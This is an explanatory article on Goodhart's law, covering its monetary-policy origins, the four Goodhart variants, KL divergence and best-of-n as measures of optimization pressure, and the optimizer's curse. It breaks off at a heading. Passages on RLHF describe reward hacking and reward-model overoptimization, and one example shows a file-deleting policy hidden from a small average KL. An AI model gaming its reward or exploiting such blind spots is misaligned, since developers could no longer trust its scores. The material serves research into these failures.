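# Goodhart's law, optimization pressure and the growth of measurement error

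## Goals, measures and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people start using it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Writers on education, management and machine learning have since extended it to almost any case in which someone pursues a number instead of what the number was meant to measure.

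A school test covers a small part of what a pupil has learned, but the mark is a fair guide to the rest as long as nobody prepares for those particular questions. Around 1970, a remedial programme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, paid outside contractors according to how much each pupil's score rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions that would appear in the final test. When this came out, they replied that a higher score on that test was the agreed goal. Engineers who choose between versions of a machine-learning model by their scores on a fixed set of questions run a similar risk, because the highest-scoring version may have had the answers in its training data.

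### From a footnote to a proverb

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so they looked for a quantity that moved with it and that they could influence more directly. The obvious candidate was the money supply, which has several definitions. Narrow money is roughly cash and current accounts, and broad money adds deposits that earn interest. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls working at the Bank of England on an equation for how much money the public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. In 1970 the relationship looked stable for both definitions. The Bank used that stability as one argument for lifting its long-standing limits on bank lending, because if the demand for money responded predictably to interest rates, interest rates alone could restrain it.

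The limits ended in 1971. Over the next two years, broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, and the equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart's explanation is that banks, now free to compete, offered such high rates on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Such loans increase broad money without anyone buying anything. Critics at the time blamed loose monetary policy instead. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not adopted as its main indicator, kept working.

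Other countries had similar trouble in those years, and the definition that broke down worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this pattern as a joke law, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". In a later text, reposted on a blog as Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's worked-out argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one.

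According to Goodhart, each central bank tended to choose the definition of money with the most stable record up to that date. The best record among several is partly due to luck, so the chosen definition would probably have become less stable even if choosing it had no effect. But luck alone would only bring its stability back towards that of the others, and Goodhart found that it became less stable than they were. This suggests that using the definition for control caused some of the decline, though the evidence comes from a handful of countries in years that also included an oil shock and a property crash.

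Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, arrived at a parallel law at about the same time as Goodhart, and arguably earlier. According to Campbell's law, the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. For example, some American police departments came under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, possibly including some he had not committed. This made both the statistic less accurate and the sentencing less just.

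The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), which deals with audit in British universities, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She meant that the more people come to expect a certain examination result, the less well that result distinguishes one student from another. She was rewording a version she cited from Keith Hoskin's 1996 chapter on the history of accountability: "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern traces the problem to a 1792 proposal to mark every Cambridge examination answer with a number, because once performance was given a number, a target could be set for it. Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* quotes her account at length.

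These are different claims, and later writers often conflate them. Goodhart wrote about a pattern in data that a policymaker had hoped to use as a guide. A central bank whose equation collapses can no longer use it to guide policy, but the collapse does not itself raise inflation. Strathern's famous sentence is also about what we can learn from the measure, although the abstract of her paper goes further and describes audit as having a life of its own "that jeopardizes the life it audits". Of the classic wordings, only Campbell's is explicit that the underlying activity suffers. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law*, written for researchers, defines the law differently, as the observation that measuring something changes behaviour, which does not require a target.

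Even the original claim is false as a universal rule. The economics writer Noah Smith, whom Unintended Consequences also quotes, offers hand-washing as a counterexample. Populations that washed their hands more had less communicable disease. Governments then used laws and school lessons to make people wash more, and the correlation is still there. Washing removes germs, so pressure to raise the measure acts on a cause of the goal. This example is consistent with Goodhart's 1975 wording, in which regularities "tend to" collapse, but it contradicts his 1997 version, in which they "will collapse".

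### Terms

The *goal*, written G, is what the person setting the task wants, and usually nobody can measure it directly. The *proxy*, or *measure*, written M, is the score that people or machines optimize in its place. The *measurement error* is the difference M − G for a given option or behaviour, which gives

M = G + error.

The subtraction only works if M and G are on the same scale, so a modeller with a test mark and a vague idea of "learning" must first decide how to convert between them. "Error" here includes both random noise, such as a pupil's lucky guess, and the marks that the Texarkana contractors gained through memorized answers.

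Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores, called *rewards*. The rule by which the system acts is its *policy*. A language model's policy is the probability of it producing each possible output, given a prompt. Training shifts those probabilities towards outputs with higher reward. The reward is nearly always a proxy for the goal, and *reward hacking* means gaining reward through behaviour that does not serve that goal.

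Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so developers commonly train a second model to supply the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns from many of these comparisons to score single outputs. It is usually fitted to the recorded choices by assuming that the probability a person prefers output a to output b is 1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))), where r is the score. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The language model, or policy, then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the *reference policy*, the model as it was before this stage. Raters may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant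 right one. The reward model is also trained on only a finite sample of their choices, and may score outputs unlike any in that sample inaccurately. Training raises the score whether the gain comes from more helpful answers or from either kind of error.

### Overstatement, lost information and harm

Suppose three pupils have knowledge that would rate 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 if it could be observed directly, and at first a test gives them exactly those marks. The school then makes the average mark a target. The table shows three ways a teacher might respond.

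| Teacher's response | Knowledge (G) | Marks (M) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: the honest test | 40, 60, 80 | 40, 60, 80 | 0 |
| Coaches exam technique after hours | 40, 60, 80 | 50, 70, 90 | 10 |
| Changes every mark to 90 | 40, 60, 80 | 90, 90, 90 | 30 |
| Replaces a month of lessons with drill | 35, 55, 75 | 50, 70, 90 | 15 |

Coaching makes the marks overstate the pupils' knowledge by 10 points, but the marks still rank the pupils correctly and nobody has learned less. Changing every mark to 90 destroys the information in the marks, though it doesn't reduce what anyone has learned. Changing every mark to 60 would make the average exactly right, but the marks would be just as useless for telling the pupils apart. Replacing lessons with drill lowers each pupil's knowledge by 5 points. The marks still rank the pupils perfectly, so a researcher who checked only the correlation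 between marks and knowledge would miss the damage.

A proxy M can overstate the goal G, meaning that M exceeds G on average among the options the process selects. M can also stop being informative, so that differences in M among those options no longer predict differences in G. Finally, pursuing M can make G worse. None of these effects implies the others, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest. Goodhart later pointed out that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they met it, and may ignore manipulation of the result when they see it.

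"Worse" also needs a baseline. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy score still rises while the goal falls. If a school pushes for higher marks and, as marks rise, average knowledge goes from 60 to 75 and then down to 70, the school has overoptimized, but its pupils still know more than when it began. The claim that optimization eventually stops helping is therefore much weaker than the claim that it leaves people worse off than if they had never optimized. Formal work on the law has begun to make similar distinctions. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes attempts to distinguish proxies whose optimization serves an unknown goal from proxies whose optimization harms it.

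### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The same bad outcome can come about in several ways. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of AI alignment, listed four in an online post in December 2017, and the paper with David Manheim made them more exact. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a regulator, who might be a ministry or an engineer, facing a system with many possible states s. The regulator cares about G(s) but can see only M(s), and so permits just those states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Raising c is a simple form of selection pressure. The four kinds are these:

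- *Regressional.* Selecting for a high M also selects for a high error, because M contains noise. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest person in a country is unlikely to be its best player.
- *Extremal.* A very high M can lie in a region where the usual relationship between M and G no longer holds. Wind gauges may read too low beyond the speeds their makers designed them for, and above that point the readings no longer predict damage as they did.
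- *Causal.* The regulator's own intervention breaks the link between M and G. A teacher who alters grades changes M and teaches nobody anything.
- *Adversarial.* Someone with different goals exploits the regulator's reliance on M. Officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, whereupon people bred cobras to kill, and the country ended up with more of them.

Regressional and extremal effects can arise from selection among existing states alone. A causal effect requires an intervention, and an adversarial effect requires a second agent, who may use any of the other mechanisms. The categories therefore overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant say. The Texarkana contractors were adversaries in this sense, and they produced a causal effect by raising the score in a way that bypassed learning. Goodhart's own case is hard to classify. The Bank changed the system when it lifted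 the lending limits, which looks causal, but the borrowers who re-deposited their loans were pursuing their own ends and had no interest in what the Bank was measuring.

That awkwardness supports a complaint in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the original post, that "adversarial" is too broad a category to be of much use. The same critic doubts that regressional effects should be named after Goodhart, and has a point about the history. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, but in their own regressional model, where the error is normally distributed, that relationship does not collapse. A higher M still means a higher G on average, though by less than one would expect from the score. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*,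 classifies the causes differently, under the headings in that title. Whatever the regressional case is called, it is worth keeping in view because it requires no change in the world and no bad faith, and because Manheim and Garrabrant hold that it affects every inexact measure.

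## Optimization pressure and how it is measured

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly a process favours options that score high on the proxy M. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator increases it by raising the threshold that a state must reach. A developer increases it by drawing more outputs and keeping the best, or by training a model for longer against a reward model. To study how error grows with pressure, researchers quantify pressure in at least four ways: the fraction of options that survive selection, the number of options compared, how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and the proxy score it has reached. In a simple search, the surviving fraction falls as the other three measures rise, but the four can give very different results when researchers compare different kinds of optimizer.

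### Fractions and sample counts

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure based on the fraction of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal, so a one-in-a-million outcome comes to about 19.9 bits. Counting fails when there are infinitely many outcomes, so *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the fraction with the probability of doing at least as well under a default distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimizer. For a language model, the natural default is the reference policy. If 1% of its outputs score 7 or more, keeping only those outputs is about 6.6 bits of selection.

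The fraction depends only on how M ranks the options, so neither the units of M nor the size of the gain affects it. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good the solution is. The best of a million nearly identical answers may be hardly better than the average one. The fraction also depends on the choice of default. A commenter on the 2023 post points out that getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert.

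Another commenter, on Yudkowsky's post, would reserve the word "pressure" for the effort of searching, such as the number of steps times the work each one takes. Effort in this sense differs from selection, because a better algorithm can find the same option with less work. The error in M depends on which option the process picks, regardless of the effort spent finding it.

*Best-of-n* means drawing n outputs from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With n = 1 there is no optimization pressure. If no two outputs tie, a new output from the reference policy has a higher proxy score than the selected one with probability 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the top one. It is easy to report n, but it has no meaning for a policy changed through training, so researchers usually use KL divergence for those policies.

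### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, compares two probability distributions over the same outputs. Take an output y from the optimized policy π, and divide its probability under π by its probability under the reference policy π_ref. The logarithm of this ratio is positive if optimization made y more common and negative if it made y rarer. KL is the average of that logarithm over the outputs of π:

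KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

KL is in *nats* when computed with natural logarithms and in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose the reference policy answers "yes" to a question half the time and the optimized policy does so 90% of the time. Then KL is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the optimized policy always answered "yes", KL would be log 2, or about 0.69 nats. KL is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite if π produces something that π_ref never would. Swapping the two policies in the example gives 0.51 nats instead of 0.37, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. With many prompts, researchers average KL over them.

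For a hard cut-off, KL and the fraction kept are equivalent measures of optimization pressure. If a process keeps only the top fraction w of the reference policy's outputs, each output it keeps becomes 1/w times as likely, so KL is exactly log(1/w). Keeping the top 1% gives a KL of 4.6 nats, or the 6.6 bits above.

### The best-of-n formula

Best-of-n is a softer kind of selection, and its KL takes a few more steps. Give every output a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy score, so that a single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The winner's density at u is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, and since the original density was 1, this is also the ratio of new to old probability. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/n, which gives

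KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n tried in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Keeping only the top quarter of outputs comes to 1.39 nats, more than twice the figure for best-of-4, because all four draws miss the top quarter about 32% of the time and best-of-4 then returns a lower-scoring output.

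The derivation assumes that scores vary continuously and never tie. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact if each output has its own score and the distribution of scores is continuous with no gaps. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula is only an upper bound for a finite set of outputs, though many papers had used it as if it always held. Its example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true KL levels off at 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps rising and reaches 5.9 at n = 1,000.

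The formula overestimates the KL when a few answers carry much of the probability. Beirami and colleagues found it loose at n of about 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" If scores never tie and no output has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For long answers that each have a probability below one in 100 million, the excess is at most 0.02 nats at n = 1,000. Pass/fail scores produce ties however long the outputs are, so this bound doesn't apply to them. If half of a model's programs pass a set of tests, the KL from best-of-n can never exceed 0.69 nats.

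### Diminishing returns from more samples

Suppose scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of n draws usually lies near the level that one draw in n exceeds. Nobel's lecture notes, *Gaussian Extreme Values* (2023), bound the chance that a normal draw exceeds x by e^(−x²/2) when x is at least 1. Setting this bound equal to 1/n and solving for x gives √(2 log n). Doubling x therefore requires quadrupling log n, which means raising n to the fourth power.

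The true expected maximum is lower than √(2 log n) and approaches it very slowly. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (*Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, 2014) computed exact values and urged people to stop using the approximation unless n is "fantastically large". *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values for small n. The table below describes the same selection in several ways.

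| n | Chance that a fresh output beats the winner | KL, nats | Expected proxy score, standard deviations | √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 5 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 60,001 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.69 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | 12.82 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

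Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises the expected score by 1.34 standard deviations. The next hundredfold increase, to a million, adds only 1.01.

KL for best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so the score grows roughly with the square root of KL. Mroueh proves a square-root limit for every optimization method. If the scores under the reference policy are sub-Gaussian with variance factor σ², which roughly means their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, no policy can raise the average score by more than √(2σ² × KL). Heavier tails would loosen this limit.

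### Exponential tilting

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximizes

average M − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a larger β makes the score count for more relative to the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(βM(y)) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying probabilities by an exponential of the score in this way is called *exponential tilting*. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) spells out why it is the best possible policy. After some rearranging, the quantity to be maximized equals (1/β) × [log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)]. Z doesn't depend on π, and KL is never negative, so the maximum comes when π equals π*. A developer may instead fix a limit on KL and maximize the score within it. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in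 *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, show that the unique solution to that problem is also a tilted policy.

Tilting multiplies an output's relative probability by e^β for each extra point of M. With β = 2, if two outputs were equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring output becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other. The relative probabilities of outputs with the same score don't change. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, tilting raises their mean by β, leaves their standard deviation unchanged and produces a KL divergence of β²/2 nats from the original policy. A divergence of 10 nats therefore raises the average score by 4.47 standard deviations, which equals Mroueh's limit. Best-of-60,000 sampling raises it by 4.27 at the same KL divergence.

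Best-of-n is thus close to ideal in this case, and theory suggests that this is no accident. Yang and colleagues considered a model that picks each token (a word or piece of a word) independently of the others, with a score that adds up token by token. As outputs get longer, best-of-n approaches the tilted policy if n is e raised to the KL limit. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the result to models with memory, where the KL between the two policies, divided by output length, goes to zero. The two policies can differ clearly for short outputs. In a three-output example, Beirami and colleagues found very different probabilities under tilting and best-of-n, even though the two beat the reference policy almost equally often at any given KL.

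Actual training only approximates tilting. A reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the model's parameters in small steps, each starting from the policy produced by the last. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, whereas for best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n. According to OpenAI, its reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before performance on the intended goal began to decline. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per answer to reach that distance. Best-of-n also can only choose among outputs sampled from the reference policy. If an output has a one-in-a-billion chance, 60,000 samples will almost certainly miss it, but training can make it common by strengthening tendencies that lead to it.

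### KL as a yardstick

KL is a sensible way to order runs that share one method, one reference policy and one proxy. Raising β in a tilted policy, for example, raises both KL and the average score until no further gain is possible. KL is less reliable for comparing different methods, because a policy can move far from the reference without any change in its score. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) sorts outputs into groups and splits KL into movement between groups and movement within them. If all the outputs in each group have equal scores, movement within a group has no effect on the average score. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between British and American spelling at 20 independent places in an answer, and the reward model scores both spellings the same. A policy that always uses British spelling has moved 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats, which is farther than best-of-1,000,000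 moves, but its average score is unchanged.

Training can waste KL in this way, although tilting never does. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the goal and to overoptimize. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

KL can also be small when the policy has changed in an important way. Suppose a policy matches the reference except on one prompt in 10,000, where it always produces a command that deletes the user's files. If the reference policy produces that command one time in a million on those prompts, KL is 13.8 nats on them but only 0.0014 nats averaged over all prompts.

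Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a smaller example. Three equally likely outputs are all worth 0 on the goal, but the proxy wrongly gives one of them a score of 1. A policy that puts 70% probability on one of the correctly scored outputs and splits the rest evenly moves 0.280 nats from the starting distribution and lowers the average error from 0.33 to 0.15. Another policy, which raises the probability of the wrongly scored output to 40%, moves only 0.013 nats, but its average error is 0.40. A larger KL alone therefore doesn't imply a larger error. The example doesn't show that KL misorders policies produced by a single method, because an optimizer that maximizes M would never produce the 70% policy.

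KL can still limit how much the average error changes. Wahi notes that if all errors lie within a range of width R, the average error can change by at most R × √(KL/2). At 0.02 nats, this limit is a tenth of the range. At 10 nats, it is more than twice the range, which is uninformative because the average can't change by more than R anyway.

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score itself as another measure of pressure, since the optimizer raises it directly. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against proxy score than against KL, though reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in proxy score for the same gain in the goal, and later reaches a higher peak. But the score has arbitrary units, so doubling every score doubles the apparent pressure without changing which samples best-of-n picks. Dividing by the standard deviation under the reference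 policy fixes this for a single reward model. It doesn't make two reward models comparable, because a score three standard deviations above the mean may be a one-in-a-thousand event on one and much more common on another.

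## Choosing the best by a noisy measure

If proxy scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 outputs scores about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. That lead is partly real and partly error. Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, which has normally distributed noise, is the simplest model for separating the two.

### Splitting a score into goal and error

Suppose that G and the error both have mean 0 and are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. The variance of a quantity is the square of its standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add, so Var(M) = Var(G) + Var(error). Someone who sees only a score m wants to know the average G among options with that score. Define

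k = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

The remainder G − kM is uncorrelated with M, because the covariance of G with M is Var(G), and the covariance of kM with M is k × Var(M), which is also Var(G). When G and the error are independent and normal, this lack of correlation makes the remainder independent of M, so it averages 0 at every score. That leaves

average G at score m = k × m,

and the other (1 − k) × m is error. If the means aren't 0, the formula applies to distances from the mean.

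Eric Neyman, in *How much do you believe your results?*, imagines a government that tests 2,000 health treatments in randomized trials. The true benefits and the trial errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so k is one half. A treatment that scores 4 has an expected benefit of 2, and the other 2 points are luck. This is true even though each trial is unbiased, meaning that if the government repeated one treatment's trial many times, the scores would average out to its true benefit. The factor k applies to a different average, the average benefit of all treatments with a given score. Benefits of 4 are so rare that a score of 4 usually comes from a decent treatment and a lucky trial.

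Gao and colleagues prove that the formula also holds approximately when the noise isn't normal, provided that G is normal and the noise is independent and stays within a narrow enough range. They point out that if such noise were the only problem with a reward model, the goal would always rise with the proxy score. In their experiments the goal eventually fell, so such noise can't have been the only problem.

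In best-of-n, the winner's expected score is the standard deviation of M times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The table splits that score into its two parts, with Var(G) = 1.

| n | Standard deviation of the error | Winner's expected score | Expected goal | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
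| 1,000 | 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 5.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The winner's expected error rises with n and with the error variance. In the noisiest row, the winner has an expected score of 7.25 but an expected true value of 1.45. That is still much better than the average of 0 for an option picked at random, although about one winner in twenty in that row is worse than the average option. Choosing by a perfect measure would give an expected true value of 3.24 at n = 1,000. The share of that gain achieved with a noisy measure equals the correlation between M and G, which is 89%, 71% and 45% for the three noise levels.

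Noise therefore makes the choice worse, but in this model more optimization pressure never does harm. Going from 10 options to a million roughly triples both the error and the G of the chosen option. Much of this depends on the error being unrelated to G. If bad options tend to have large positive errors, a higher score is weaker evidence of a higher G. If G and the error are jointly normal, a higher score is evidence of a lower G when their covariance is below −Var(G).

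### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts, who help firms choose between projects by estimating what each is worth, call this inflation of the highest estimate the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Auction theorists already knew a version of this, the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is likely to have overestimated the item's value.

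In Smith and Winkler's first example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, three options are all truly worth 0 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and all of that is error. With ten options it averages 1.54. Choosing the highest estimate does no harm here, because the options are equally good. If the true values differ, the errors have less influence on which option is chosen. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave this last figure as 0.22 because of a mistake in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after a reader noticed it.

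The general proof, as Ben-Haim gives it, takes only a few lines. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. By definition M(w) is at least M(b), and G(w) is at most G(b). Subtracting one from the other gives

M(w) − G(w) ≥ M(b) − G(b).

The errors don't affect which option is b, and b's estimate is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages 0. The left-hand side, the winner's error, therefore averages at least 0. If there are no ties, it averages more than 0 whenever the errors sometimes lead to the wrong choice. The argument doesn't require normal distributions or errors that are independent of each other.

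Errors that all the options share don't contribute to the curse. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the higher estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If the two errors are always the same, the average overstatement is 0. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing one oil field, which all rely on the same guess about how much oil is there. Similarly, if a reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, best-of-n still picks the same answer.

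According to the statistician Andrew Gelman in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the curse is that the naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will bring is too optimistic, not that the decisions are bad. Gelman and two colleagues found the same bias in decision trees in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler.

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim, explained in *Goodhart's Curse* on the reference site Arbital, that a powerful agent optimizing M in place of G will tend to find options where M is higher than G. This happens even without ill will, because such errors are most common among options with a very high M. A more capable agent searches more options, either by listing them or by moving step by step towards higher scores, and so finds larger errors.

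The errors Yudkowsky has in mind are mistakes in how people defined or taught the measure, and unlike noise, they don't average out with repetition. Repeating a clinical trial reduces the effect of luck, but a reward model that overrates an answer will give it the same inflated score every time. The formula for k still applies if the mistakes are scattered across the options like random noise, but it can't be relied on if they are concentrated among the bad options.

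An example on the same page shows that choosing the action with the highest estimated value can be worse than choosing at random. Five actions are each worth $10, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five are each worth −$20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. One of the bad actions has the highest estimate about nine times in ten, so choosing by estimate yields roughly −$17 on average, compared with −$5 for choosing at random. This happens even though all ten estimates are unbiased, because the worst actions also have the noisiest estimates.

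Arbital says that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and credits Garrabrant with a counterexample. If M and G are jointly normal and positively correlated, picking the highest M is the best available strategy and will probably get a very high G. Overestimating the chosen option is close to unavoidable, but it does damage only if the measure has some further fault.

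### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before any measurement, and a model of how far the estimates tend to be off. The analyst uses Bayes' rule to do this, then chooses the option with the highest expected true value. In the normal model, this expected value is k × m. Statisticians call the correction *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the average.

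If the estimates are all equally noisy, k is the same for every option. Shrinkage then corrects the predicted 7.25 in the table to an accurate 1.45, but the same option wins. Shrinkage can change the choice only when some estimates are noisier than others.

The charity evaluator GiveWell gives an everyday example in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, built this intuition into its formula by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

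GiveWell found no formal justification for the number ten, and believes that obscure beers overtook famous ones when BeerAdvocate lowered it from some higher value. The variance formula suggests what would justify it. Averaging v reviews divides the error variance of a single review by v, so k equals v/(v + c), where c is the variance of a single review's error divided by the variance of quality between beers. Ten is right if the first variance is ten times the second, which a site with many reviews per beer could check. Adjusting estimates for charities is harder because, as GiveWell says, it isn't clear whether to shrink the estimate for a deworming programme towards the average deworming programme, health charity or act of altruism.

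A larger claimed value can even imply a lower expected value. Suppose that actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that someone claims an action has a value of X on evidence so weak that the standard deviation of the error is also X. The action's expected value is then X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1 and about 0.1 for a claim of 10.

Neyman's government runs a second round of trials with unequal noise. A thousand trials have error with a standard deviation of 1, as before, and another thousand, with fewer patients, have error with a standard deviation of 3. The true benefits are equally spread in both groups. For the noisy trials, k is 0.1. Their highest score will be around 10, higher than any score from the precise trials, but the treatment behind it has an expected benefit of about 1. The highest score from the precise trials averages 4.58, and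 the treatment behind it has an expected benefit of 2.29. A government that picks the highest raw score would therefore do better without the noisy trials, while one that shrinks the scores first loses nothing by including them.

### When nobody knows which scores are noisy

Now suppose that the options carry no label. Half have an error variance of 0.25 and half have an error variance of 4, and G again has a variance of 1 in both halves. For a precise option the expected goal is 0.8m, and for a noisy one it is 0.2m. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an option with score m is precise, from how often each half produces such a score:

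r = 1 / (1 + 0.5 × e^(0.3m²)).

The expected goal is m × (0.8r + 0.2(1 − r)).

| Score | Probability that the option is precise | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 38% | 0.85 |
| 2.5 | 23% | 0.85 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.81 |
| 3.5 | 5% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 2% | 0.84 |

Between scores of about 2.25 and 3.35, the expected goal falls as the score rises. A higher score suggests that the option is better but also that its measurement was noisy, and in this range the second effect is larger. At still higher scores, nearly every option has a noisy measurement, so a higher score barely changes how reliable the measurement is likely to be, and the expected goal rises again by about 0.2 per point. The error causes this dip even though it is unbiased and unrelated to G, and nobody is gaming the measure.

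The dip is shallow and applies to options with particular scores. A regulator who permits everything above a threshold also gets options with much higher scores, and the average goal among the permitted options still rises slightly, from 0.86 at a threshold of 2 to 0.88 at a threshold of 3. With a wider gap in noise, this average falls too. When Neyman uses standard deviations of 1 and 10, it drops from 0.37 at a threshold of 1 to 0.12 at a threshold of 4. This is overoptimization in the full sense, because the average score keeps rising. The average goal doesn't fall below 0, its value with no selection, because any positive score is still at least faint evidence of a positive G. Selection does worse than chance only when noise goes together with low value, as in Arbital's ten actions.

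Neyman finally lets the noise level vary from trial to trial with no upper limit, which makes the errors heavy-tailed. The expected benefit then peaks at 0.57, when the score is about 2.8, and never recovers at higher scores.

### Whether a Bayesian agent escapes

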